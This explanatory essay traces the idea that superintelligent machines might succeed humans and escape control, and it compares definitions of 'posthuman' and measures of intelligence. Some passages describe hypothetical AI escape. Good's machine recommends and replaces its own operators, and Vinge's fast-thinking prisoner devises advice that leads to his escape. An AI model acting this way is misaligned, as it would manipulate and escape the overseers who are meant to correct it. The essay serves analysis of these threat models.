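# Superintelligent AI as a Route to Posthumanity, and Whether It Could Escape Human Control

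## Where the idea came from and what it claims

The most quoted statement of the belief that intelligent machines will succeed human beings is a conference paper, Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). It predicted that within thirty years people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years. He therefore gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, and the wider window runs until 2030.

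Vinge based his confidence mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware over decades. He listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: engineers might build computers that are "awake" and cleverer than people, a large computer network might wake up together with its users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than AI, but noticed that people who talk about superhuman minds usually imagine an AI project.

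He expected that a greater-than-human intelligence, whichever of these routes produced it, would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent beings in still less time. He compared this with evolution. Natural selection works only through trials in the world, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster again would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals.

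Vinge allowed that this might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right, hardware progress would level off and no superhuman intelligence would emerge. But if it is possible, he held, it will happen, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage. A country that outlaws the research therefore only ensures that someone else gets there first.

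### From Butler to Moravec

Much of this was old by 1993. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. He argued that they all descended from the lever and evolved through their usefulness to people, as animals evolve through natural selection. Since machines were developing much faster than any animal, he concluded that humanity was making its own successors, and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

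Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need people to feed, repair and above all reproduce them. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people could no longer manage this, their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke (Butler imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines"), and it doesn't explain how a machine might come to think. But it contains almost the whole idea of succession, about a century before AI existed. Butler developed the idea further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

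Butler thought it unlikely that machines would ever breed without human help. In 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann turned this into a question about complexity. He argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can build only automata simpler than itself, while one above that level can build copies of itself or things more complex than itself. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), quotes the relevant passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk.

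In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, said that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, citing *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk the same year, he considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but remarked that even if this worked, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species. He allowed for a longer timescale than Vinge, saying that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking.

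The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he defined it as a machine that does every kind of intellectual work far better than the cleverest person. Because designing machines is intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

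Five years later, Good returned to Turing's remedy, the power switch. Muehlhauser quotes him explaining that it might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and eventually replace them with robots. Good concluded that people had better watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, sets out the calculation step by step. The retina has about a million output fibres, and each delivers about ten results a second. A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one comparable result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has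 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a factor between the two, 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty, around 2029.

The factor of 10,000 is a guess, but on Moravec's trend a tenfold error in either direction moves the date by less than seven years. The step from processing power to intelligence is weaker, since a fast enough computer still needs the right software. Moravec expected roboticists to find that software by adding abilities to their machines a few at a time, much as evolution had done with animals.

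Moravec called the machines humanity's "artificial progeny" and looked forward to their achievements as a parent might. He mainly regretted that people alive today might have to watch from outside, so he described uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from brain to computer, as a way for them to join in. In *Mind Children* he also argued against holding back, because a deadly virus or a large asteroid will arrive sooner or later and only a big and competent culture can hope to survive it.

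### The basic terms

A *posthuman* is a being that descends from humans or from their technology but is not human, so a machine can qualify. The *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts wholly synthetic AI systems among the possible posthumans, along with people who have changed themselves radically. Bostrom also warns readers not to assume that if posthumans exist, humans must be gone.

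A *transhuman* is a person enhanced by technology who is still recognisably human. Bostrom describes the transhuman as an intermediate form, and he concedes that the concept is too vague to settle whether people who use modern medicine and computers already count as transhuman.

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it is superhuman only at chess.

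Vinge uses *singularity* to mean the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over progress and human forecasts fail. Von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded, but von Neumann seems to have meant the acceleration of technology in general. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Other writers include more in the term. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey of the field, the philosopher Vincent Müller describes the singularity as the turn after which the development of AI is out of human control as well as hard to predict. Under that definition, accepting that a singularity is coming means accepting that people will lose control, which is a separate claim and needs its own argument.

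*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend and value. *Control* is people's lasting ability to correct, stop or replace the system, even when this conflicts with its goals. People might have one without the other. A well-aligned system could do what people want even if nobody could stop it, and a badly aligned one might do limited harm if somebody could still switch it off. Müller illustrates the difficulty of alignment with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold was granted literally.

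### Six claims in one picture

In the familiar picture, people build AI systems, the systems become more intelligent than people, and then they pass beyond human understanding or control. That story contains six claims, and its tellers seldom separate them:

1. Machines can exceed human intelligence. This is a claim about what is possible, with no date attached.
2. AI will get there before enhanced or uploaded people do. This is a claim about the order of events, and it decides whether the first posthumans are machines that people built or people who changed themselves.
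3. Machines of this kind would improve their successors fast. Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement; the speed needs further support.
4. People could not understand them, in the sense of following their reasons or predicting what they will do.
5. People could not control them.
6. They could continue without people, which means running, repairing and reproducing themselves with no human labour.

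The claims about improvement, understanding, control and survival describe what would happen if somebody built such machines, so a person can accept or reject each without deciding whether anybody will.

The claims are also independent, so any one could be false while others are true. If Vinge was right that amplifying human intelligence is easier, then AI does not come first, but the fast improvement he described could still follow. Butler's machines rule the world but cannot reproduce without their human servants, so people remain indispensable after losing control. Good allowed for people controlling an intelligence explosion, provided that the first machine is docile. Understanding and control are separate in everyday life too. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning can still refuse the operation, and a prisoner may understand a guard without having any control over him. Von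 Neumann's argument suggests that a machine might continue without people even if it had little intelligence, as bacteria do.

The six claims together can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If, for illustration, each has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are statistically independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. The real figure might well be higher, because evidence for one claim can count as evidence for another. For example, Müller notes that the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence depends to a significant extent on how quickly it arrives, so a reason to expect fast improvement is also some reason to expect trouble with control. Some of the outcomes people fear also don't require all six claims to be true. People could lose control of machines that improved slowly or still depended on human labour.

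Writers who agreed about the forecast have disagreed widely about whether the outcome would be good. Butler predicted that humans would be comfortably domesticated, and he called for war to prevent it. Moravec was delighted by the civilisation he foresaw, which would spread outward from the sun and turn lifeless matter into mind. In a 1970 passage quoted by Muehlhauser, Good considered a world in which machines had taken over, people had died out and nothing was conscious. He put its value at zero, which he still ranked above the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery. Vinge thought human extinction was possible and perhaps not the most frightening possibility. Even in the kindest version he could imagine, minds would copy, merge and resize themselves, and he doubted that ideas of good and evil made for separate, unchanging selves would apply to them.

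## What would make a machine posthuman

Philosophers disagree about what would make a machine posthuman. It isn't enough to descend from human technology and not be human, since a pocket calculator meets both conditions and nobody would call it posthuman. Nick Bostrom requires an ability far beyond the human range. Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, requires a reproductive barrier. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University in Britain, requires independence from the human world. A capable enough AI system could therefore be posthuman by Bostrom's definition on the day somebody switches it on, but if it stayed dependent on the human world, it could outthink everybody for centuries without meeting Roden's.

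### Capacities and species

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a broad and central ability at a level far above anything that people alive today could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers general powers such as memory, reasoning and attention, and special ones such as the ability to understand and appreciate music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

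A being needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman. Somebody who was still vigorous at 170 would qualify even with an ordinary memory. The capacity must exceed the best that any living person can attain, so a pill that gave an average student the memory of a champion would not produce a posthuman. Bostrom's examples are people who change step by step, and his essay *Transhumanist Values* describes a posthuman as "a radically enhanced human". But the word "being" in his definition can include machines, and his earlier FAQ also allows for them.

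A machine would most likely qualify as posthuman through cognition, since it is unclear what it would mean for a program to be healthy or to enjoy life. But the definition is loose about cognition. A database already stores and recalls far more than anyone can remember, and if that counts as a posthuman memory, databases have been posthuman for decades. Bostrom could reply that memory counts only as part of a general intellect, or that a database is not a being, but he doesn't say what a being is or how general the intellect must be. He admits some sympathy with the view that the term "posthuman" causes more confusion than clarity.

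Agar's *Humanity's End* defines a species as a set whose members can normally reproduce with one another and want to, according to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010). The idea comes from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who described species as populations that do not interbreed with others. *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), Agar's own summary of the book, describes radical enhancement as raising human attributes and abilities far beyond what is currently possible. Posthumans would exist if and only if such enhancement created a reproductive barrier between the enhanced and everyone else. Great ability alone would not be enough, so a woman with a prodigious artificial memory who had children with an unenhanced man would still be human.

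Agar's definition works fairly well for enhanced people and badly for machines. An AI system cannot interbreed with people, but neither can any other inanimate object, and a system that engineers build from scratch is not an enhanced human. Taken strictly, the definition allows no machine to be posthuman, except perhaps one that began as an uploaded person. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, adds that Mayr's concept applies only to creatures that reproduce sexually, and that reproductive barriers would matter less if biotechnologists routinely moved genes between species. Bronstein raises a similar worry about a future in which most reproduction takes place in a petri dish, and suggests that a species could instead be defined as a group that takes part in a common act of social reproduction. But social reproduction presumably includes teaching and upbringing, and an AI tutor could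 take part in both.

### Leaving the human system

Roden begins with a claim he calls speculative posthumanism, that descendants of present-day humans could stop being human through technical alteration. This is weaker than Vinge's prediction because it does not require superintelligence or self-improving machines, and it does not imply that the descendants would be better than people. But Roden still has to explain what "descendant" and "stop being human" mean.

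Biological descent is too narrow a category for Roden's purpose, because posthumans might come from AI research or synthetic biology as well as from modified embryos. He therefore distinguishes narrow humanity, the species *Homo sapiens*, from the Wide Human, the whole system of people, tools, institutions and cultures that depend on one another. A city or a financial market needs people to operate it, much as an animal needs its organs. People, in turn, can calculate with very large numbers only because they have learned written numerals and routines such as long division. Anything is widely human as long as it depends on this system to keep functioning and contributes something to it. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and domesticated animals are therefore widely but not narrowly human, while people are both.

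The system has also shaped the species. Researchers have argued that when people took up dairy farming, around 10,000 BC, they unwittingly created an environment that favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood. Roden takes such cases as evidence that technology helped make humans, which gives him a second reason not to define descent by biology alone.

He defines wide descent recursively, by specifying a first generation and a rule for getting from any generation to the next.

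- *Basis clause.* Something is a wide human descendant if a part of the Wide Human brought it about through a technical process. That part may be biological, technological or a mixture.
- *Recursive clause.* Something is also a wide human descendant if an earlier wide human descendant brought it about through a technical process.

Suppose engineers build an AI system, which designs a second system, which designs a third. The engineers belong to the Wide Human, so the first system is a wide descendant under the basis clause. The other two are wide descendants under the recursive clause, even if no person has seen their plans. Wide descent is an easy condition to meet, and ordinary artifacts such as toothbrushes also meet it.

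The second half of the definition is more demanding. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if one of two things is true of it:

- (I) it has stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of technical alteration, or
- (II) it is a wide descendant of something that did so.

Roden calls this the disconnection thesis. Something disconnects, or goes "feral" in his words, when it becomes able to function and replicate outside the human network. The mention of technical alteration excludes ordinary strays, such as a house cat that runs wild and leaves the Wide Human only because its owner lost it. Clause II covers later generations, because the offspring of a feral machine never belonged to the Wide Human and so could not have left it.

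Clause II is too broad as written. If feral machines made a toothbrush and sold it to a human, the toothbrush would be posthuman because it descended from posthumans, even though a human was using it. Roden later restricted disconnection to agents, which excludes the toothbrush but not a household robot that feral machines built to serve people.

### Why Roden avoids "enhancement" and essences

Roden writes about "alteration" where Bostrom and Agar write about enhancement. The philosopher Allen Buchanan had defended "enhancement" as a nearly neutral term, since enhancing a capacity makes it work more effectively but need not improve its owner's life. Roden objects that even this mild sense leaves out some possible routes to posthumanity. He imagines people who share a rich medium of thought that uses no language. They might gradually lose speech, and with it the kind of belief or desire that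 a sentence can express, while gaining a capacity that no human has had. Because they would have exchanged one central capacity for another, "enhancement" would describe the change poorly.

His other example is the Borg, from the television series *Star Trek*. The Borg form a Collective whose great cognitive and technical powers arise from a network of "drones" that have lost their personal capacity for reflection and choice. This is a weaker objection to Bostrom's definition than it seems, because the definition requires only one capacity above the human range and allows losses elsewhere. The Collective would meet the definition if one treats it as a single being and measures its cognition. The people without language are a harder case for Bostrom, because if their new way of thinking can't be measured on any human scale, nobody can say that it exceeds the human maximum.

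Roden argues that essential properties, which no member of a kind can lack, have no part in the best scientific explanations of living things. Biologists explain the origin of a species by differences among particular organisms and populations. If humans were essentially rational, a descendant that lost its reason would stop being human, and philosophers could describe each sort of posthuman by what it had lost. Roden shares the view that a species is a large, scattered individual rather than a type with a defining trait, and he thinks of the Wide Human in the same way. A thing is widely human by being part of the Wide Human, much as a town is Norwegian by being part of Norway, whatever the town is like.

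A critic could answer that biology does not settle whether there is a human essence, because "human" may have defining conditions in ethics or law that biologists do not need. Even if the critic is right, Roden's disconnection thesis is unaffected, because it is compatible with a human essence but does not rely on one.

### The same cases under each definition

The definitions give different results when applied to the same examples. The Borg of the television series are aliens, so the last row uses a hypothetical version that began with humans.

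| Case | Bostrom: a capacity far beyond any current human's | Agar: a reproductive barrier after radical enhancement | Roden: disconnection from the Wide Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toothbrush | No | No | No, it is part of the Wide Human |
| A theorem-proving AI in a data centre that people run | Yes, if it is a "being" and its reasoning far exceeds the best mathematician's | No, it is not an enhanced human | No, it depends on people |
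| An enhanced person living among others | Yes, if one central capacity is far beyond the human range | No, while the person can and would have children with the unenhanced | No |
| A simple machine that feeds and copies itself in the wild | No | No | Yes |
| The Borg | Yes for the Collective, doubtful for one drone | Yes, if drones no longer reproduce with other people | Yes, if the Collective can maintain and extend itself without the human system |

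On Roden's view, superintelligence is not sufficient for being posthuman. He says that current AI systems need people to build and maintain them and other human artefacts to power them, and this could remain true of a system far cleverer than any person. Superintelligence is not necessary either. A solar-powered crawler that gathered scrap and assembled copies of itself would be posthuman even if it were less intelligent than a wasp. Roden thinks that beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to disconnect, though he doesn't rule it out. A clever machine might well have a better chance of disconnecting, but its cleverness would then be the cause of the disconnection rather than part of what "posthuman" means.

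Samuel Butler's machines rule over people but cannot reproduce without them. Roden's definition of "posthuman" concerns self-sufficiency, not rule, so these machines are still widely human, and a planet under their rule would contain no posthumans. This will seem wrong to anyone who uses "posthuman" to mean whatever takes over from humanity.

### Where disconnection begins

Machines can depend on people to different degrees. Robots might replace the failed chips in a data centre while people still ran the power station, and ten years later run the power station too while people still mined the copper. Roden accepts this. He compares disconnection to the formation of a species, which can be slow, and allows that disconnection might stop halfway.

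Roden is concerned only with dependence on the human system. Complete independence can't be the standard, because people depend on gut bacteria and on insects that pollinate their crops without being part of the insect world. A machine that used sunlight and minerals from the sea would need its surroundings as much as a whale does, but it could still be disconnected from the human system.

Parasites are a harder case. According to Roden, a widely human thing both depends on the human system and contributes to it. Suppose somebody alters a useful program so that it becomes a computer worm, which only copies itself from machine to machine. The worm contributes nothing, so under this definition the technical alteration has stopped it from being widely human. But it would disappear if people turned off their computers, so it has not gone feral in the sense of functioning independently. The two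 descriptions of leaving the Wide Human therefore give opposite answers. Independence is clearly the criterion Roden cares about, and the contribution requirement should probably be dropped.

Roden (2018) revises the thesis in *Disconnection at the Limit*. He makes explicit that only agents can disconnect, because otherwise ruins and discarded phones would become posthuman as soon as people had no use for them. He also describes disconnection as a change after which things can acquire purposes that humans did not set, whereas in 2013 he stressed functioning and replication. An AI system that pursued its own aims on rented servers would have such purposes, but it would still stop if people stopped running the power station. The 2018 wording gives some support for calling this system posthuman, though the 2013 wording counts against it.

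The restriction to agents raises the question of what an agent is. Daryl Wennemann holds that a true agent is a person, able to reflect and to answer to reasons as a member of a moral community. Posthumans would then have to be social beings rather like people, however odd their bodies. Roden contrasts this with his own much less demanding definition, under which a minimal agent is a self-maintaining system with some capacity to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things.

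Roden then gives a counterexample even to this, a "hyperplastic" agent that could change any detail of its body or structure and still keep the power to make further changes. Only that power would stay constant, so the agent would not be maintaining itself in any familiar sense, and people might not recognise it as an agent. If there can be agents that nobody could recognise, no rule will let an observer identify which events are disconnections. Roden accepts that his thesis "has no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs". He adds that the Wide Human may itself be a reification of "us", a loose collection of things that looks like a single object because it has a single name.

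Roden allows that even a finished disconnection might escape notice. That is a bigger concession than admitting a blurred boundary, since people can now tell Latin from French even though nobody can name the year in which one became the other. But the concession depends heavily on hyperplastic agents, which he calls an ideal limit that may be impossible in worlds like the actual one. A rough test for the machines that people are likely to build is still whether they would keep running, repairing themselves and multiplying if all human labour stopped. A toothbrush would fail at once and a present-day data centre fairly soon, but a colony of self-copying robots might pass.

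### Whether there was ever a pure human to supersede

Critical posthumanists, who belong to a school in the humanities, reject the question in this form. Herbrechter explains in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that the "post" in the school's name means after human*ism*, not after the human. Humanism here is the belief that human beings are exceptional and stand apart from animals and machines. Critical posthumanists want to dismantle that belief and do not predict a successor species.

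Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to challenge oppositions such as that between human and machine. N. Katherine Hayles presented the change as something that had already happened in the title of *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, sets out their case together with that of the philosopher Andy Clark, who calls people "natural-born cyborgs".

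Someone doing a long calculation on paper uses the page to hold intermediate results that they could not keep in mind. Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that any process that would count as thinking inside a head should also count as thinking outside one. On this view, minds have extended into notebooks, languages and machines for as long as people have had them. Tools also helped shape the human species, body and mind, a thesis called technogenesis that Hayles finds virtually irrefutable.

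If all this is right, humans have never been separate from technology. Hayles holds that the idea of the self-contained, autonomous individual at best described the few people with the wealth, power and leisure to see themselves that way. In her view, that idea is ending, but humanity is not. New machines are then only the latest of the technologies that have long been part of being human, and Clark concludes that to appreciate this is to "cease to believe in any posthuman future".

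The argument is strong against stories in which intelligent machines arrive like an invading army, because language models learn from text that people wrote, and the people who use them change in turn. Herbrechter grants that AI or biotechnology could develop a life of its own, but he sees the danger as coming from the people, companies and institutions that want this and push for it, rather than from any desire in the technology, and so the argument also draws attention to their responsibility.

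Roden replies by accepting almost all of it. If people are the products of changeable systems, no fixed human nature limits what those systems may produce next, so the long history of mixing is a reason to take radical change seriously. Mixing also doesn't prevent a later separation. Every child begins inside another person's body and depends on it completely, and most go on to live apart from that person. Clark's evidence for technogenesis concerns how people and their tools came to be what they are. Whether some of the tools could one day carry on without people depends instead on energy, materials and factories.

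So Clark's conclusion is too strong, although his premises do rule out the picture of pure humans facing pure machines. The critical posthumanists still have one good objection. They distrust drawing a boundary around an "us", and talk of leaving "the human system" draws one again. By 2018 Roden had come to share this distrust. Herbrechter also sees a weakness in his own side's position. He says posthumanism scores "a bit of an own goal" by embracing technogenesis so warmly, because transhumanists can agree that people have always been technological and infer that there is no reason to resist becoming more so.

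### Language models and the critical posthumanists

The school has had to apply its ideas to language models, which produce fluent text. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, argues that such models rearrange linguistic forms without access to meaning, and that people who treat them as human-like risk dehumanising one another. Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024), in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, find this too human-centred. They object to treating humans as independent subjects who use passive tools, and want critics to study the larger social and technical systems that form both the subjects and the tools.

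Hayles, in *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, counts large language models as cognitive systems. She uses five criteria: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. On her account, bacteria and plants meet them at least minimally, but a frog without its brain does not. A language model meets a modified version, because it senses a "conceptual environment" built from human writing instead of its physical surroundings. She denies that it has a self in the human sense, partly because it keeps no long-term memory. That reason is the weakest part of her argument, because it applies to the generation of ChatGPT 3.5, the model she tested, and designers can add memory.

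Hayles's account of dependence is closer to Roden's than one might expect. Language models do not produce and maintain themselves as organisms do, and people have to supply what the models need. Hayles treats this relation as a symbiosis, the subject of her book *Bacteria to AI* (2025), and places AI in the same lineage as life, because evolution produced people and people produced the machines. This is very nearly what Roden calls wide descent, and in his terms she is describing something cognitive that descends from humans and has not disconnected. According to the description of a podcast interview with her, Disintegrator's *LONGUE DURÉE II Pt. 1 (w/ N. Katherine Hayles)* (2026), she also claims that language models differ from people in not speaking natural language at all.

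Others doubt that AI models think. In *The Cybernetic Order-word*, Gray (2026) regards the models' output as data analytics and statistical prediction, and asks why people so readily take it for intelligence. Gray looks for the answer in the history of comparing organisms with machines, which goes back to Descartes.

In *Humanism strikes back?*, Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025) say they think many of their fellow posthumanists welcomed AI too quickly because it could unsettle humanist ideas. They think technical development without human supervision, which they call "technical self-development", differs in kind from the other forms of agency that posthumanists find in the material world. They warn that scholars who overlook technical self-development may end up promoting technologies that strengthen human-centred thinking. They intend the distinction for ethics and policy, and do not predict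 whether machines will succeed humans. But it lets critical posthumanists single out machines that develop apart from people, which Clark's argument about mixture did not let them do.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan also sees a legal risk. His blog post *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim of LLM personhood* considers how to resist that claim without falling back on a reactionary humanism. Carrigan is drawn to the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati's proposal to define human beings by their relations. Donati argues that anyone who defines them by individual capacities will have to revise that definition each time a machine reproduces another capacity.

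## What it means for a machine to be more intelligent than people

The usual definition of superintelligence compares a machine with the best people but doesn't define intelligence. A blog post, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), criticizes Bostrom's work for this and defines intelligence as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a task. A comparison can be useful without a definition, since chess players can rank one another without a theory of chess skill. But a machine could be better than people in several ways, and the differences between those ways matter.

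### Fast minds, many minds and better minds

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that work together. Its owners can improve it by adding members or by organising them better.
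- A *quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that no other animal can.

Different forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. A person who worked ten times faster than normal would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at normal speed would find it only slightly sooner than one. Collectives do best on jobs that split into parts their members can work on at the same time.

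Bostrom thinks machines could outdo people in each of these ways. Electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons, computers can be larger than brains, and people can copy a program as often as they like. He also argues that any of the forms could eventually produce the others. For example, a mind that was merely fast could do the research needed to design a better one.

Human experience gives some reason to doubt the collective form. One commenter on the reading group's guide estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Under either explanation, results did not grow in proportion to the number of scientists. Machines might do better, because copies of a program could exchange memories and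 lessons directly. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect this advantage to grow as computers improve.

Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in 1993. A *weakly superhuman* mind is of human quality but thinks very fast. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters, and had little doubt that over some years of his own time the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that led to his escape. At that speed, a thousand years of thought take less than nine hours of the masters' time.

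A *strongly superhuman* mind would be qualitatively better than a human one. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He clearly thought it would not, but added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

The dog example shows that speed cannot make up for every deficiency, but not that people are in the dog's position. A dog can't write down what it has learned, whereas people built up mathematics over many centuries with brains that hardly changed. A fast mind of human quality might therefore work out how to rewire itself, in which case weak superhumanity would be a step towards the strong kind.

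### A formula for intelligence

Neither Bostrom's forms nor Vinge's come with a way to measure them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that applies to any agent, whether person, animal or machine. They could not use IQ, because an IQ score only places somebody within a population, and machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. They collected experts' informal definitions and took the common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

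Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the agent an observation and a reward after each action. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
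- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.
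- Σ (sigma) means the sum over all these environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They illustrate it with an intelligence test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but examiners would mark that wrong.

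Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess has a tiny weight because it is a complex environment. Deep Blue earns little in other environments, whereas Kasparov would still be a strong player if the rules of chess changed.

The measure has serious weaknesses. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. The simplest environments also dominate the sum. An agent that earned half the reward in one three-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score 0.0625, while perfect performance in a single 20-bit environment would add only about 0.000001. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify these weights. Legg and Hutter can answer that any measure of general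 ability needs some weights, but this gives no reason to prefer theirs.

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the score to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, not as a literal measurement. They mark three points on this continuum, including human-level AI and superintelligence. *Human-level AI*, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a rough standard, it would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable. Without that limit, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

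The theoretical limit is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives the simpler ones a higher probability, revises the probabilities after each observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. By definition, no agent has a higher Υ, although others may do better in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI, so engineers can only build approximations.

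Bostrom's definition of superintelligence sets a lower bar than Genewein and colleagues' definition, because it compares the machine with the best people rather than with whole research fields. Both definitions allow for abilities far above those of humans. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, although physics and logic would still constrain it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, many experiments cannot be sped up, and some kinds of mathematical questions have no general method of solution.

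### Objections about what machines can do

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor guide to intelligence, because designers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data. He argued that a better measure is how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC Prize, which runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet has also argued that human intelligence is specialised for human life. If abilities don't lie on one scale, "more intelligent than people" may have no definite meaning.

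A machine that surpassed the best people in every domain, including how efficiently it learns, would rank above them however the domains were weighted. The lack of a single scale for intelligence matters when a machine leads in some domains and trails in others, because the ranking then depends on the weights. This is a good reason not to call today's systems smarter than people without saying at what, but it is a weak objection to the possibility of superintelligence.

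The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on bodily know-how and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody can write these down as rules. This was a strong criticism of the AI of his day, which consisted largely of rules written by programmers, but it has less force against neural networks, which learn from examples. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, raises a newer objection to these networks. Training on a new task changes the same parameters that stored the old one, so learning tasks one after another tends to destroy earlier learning. A language model can adapt during a conversation, but its parameters stay the same. Genewein and colleagues also list continual learning among the weaknesses of current models. This objection applies to present methods, and Erden proposes a design that might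 overcome it.

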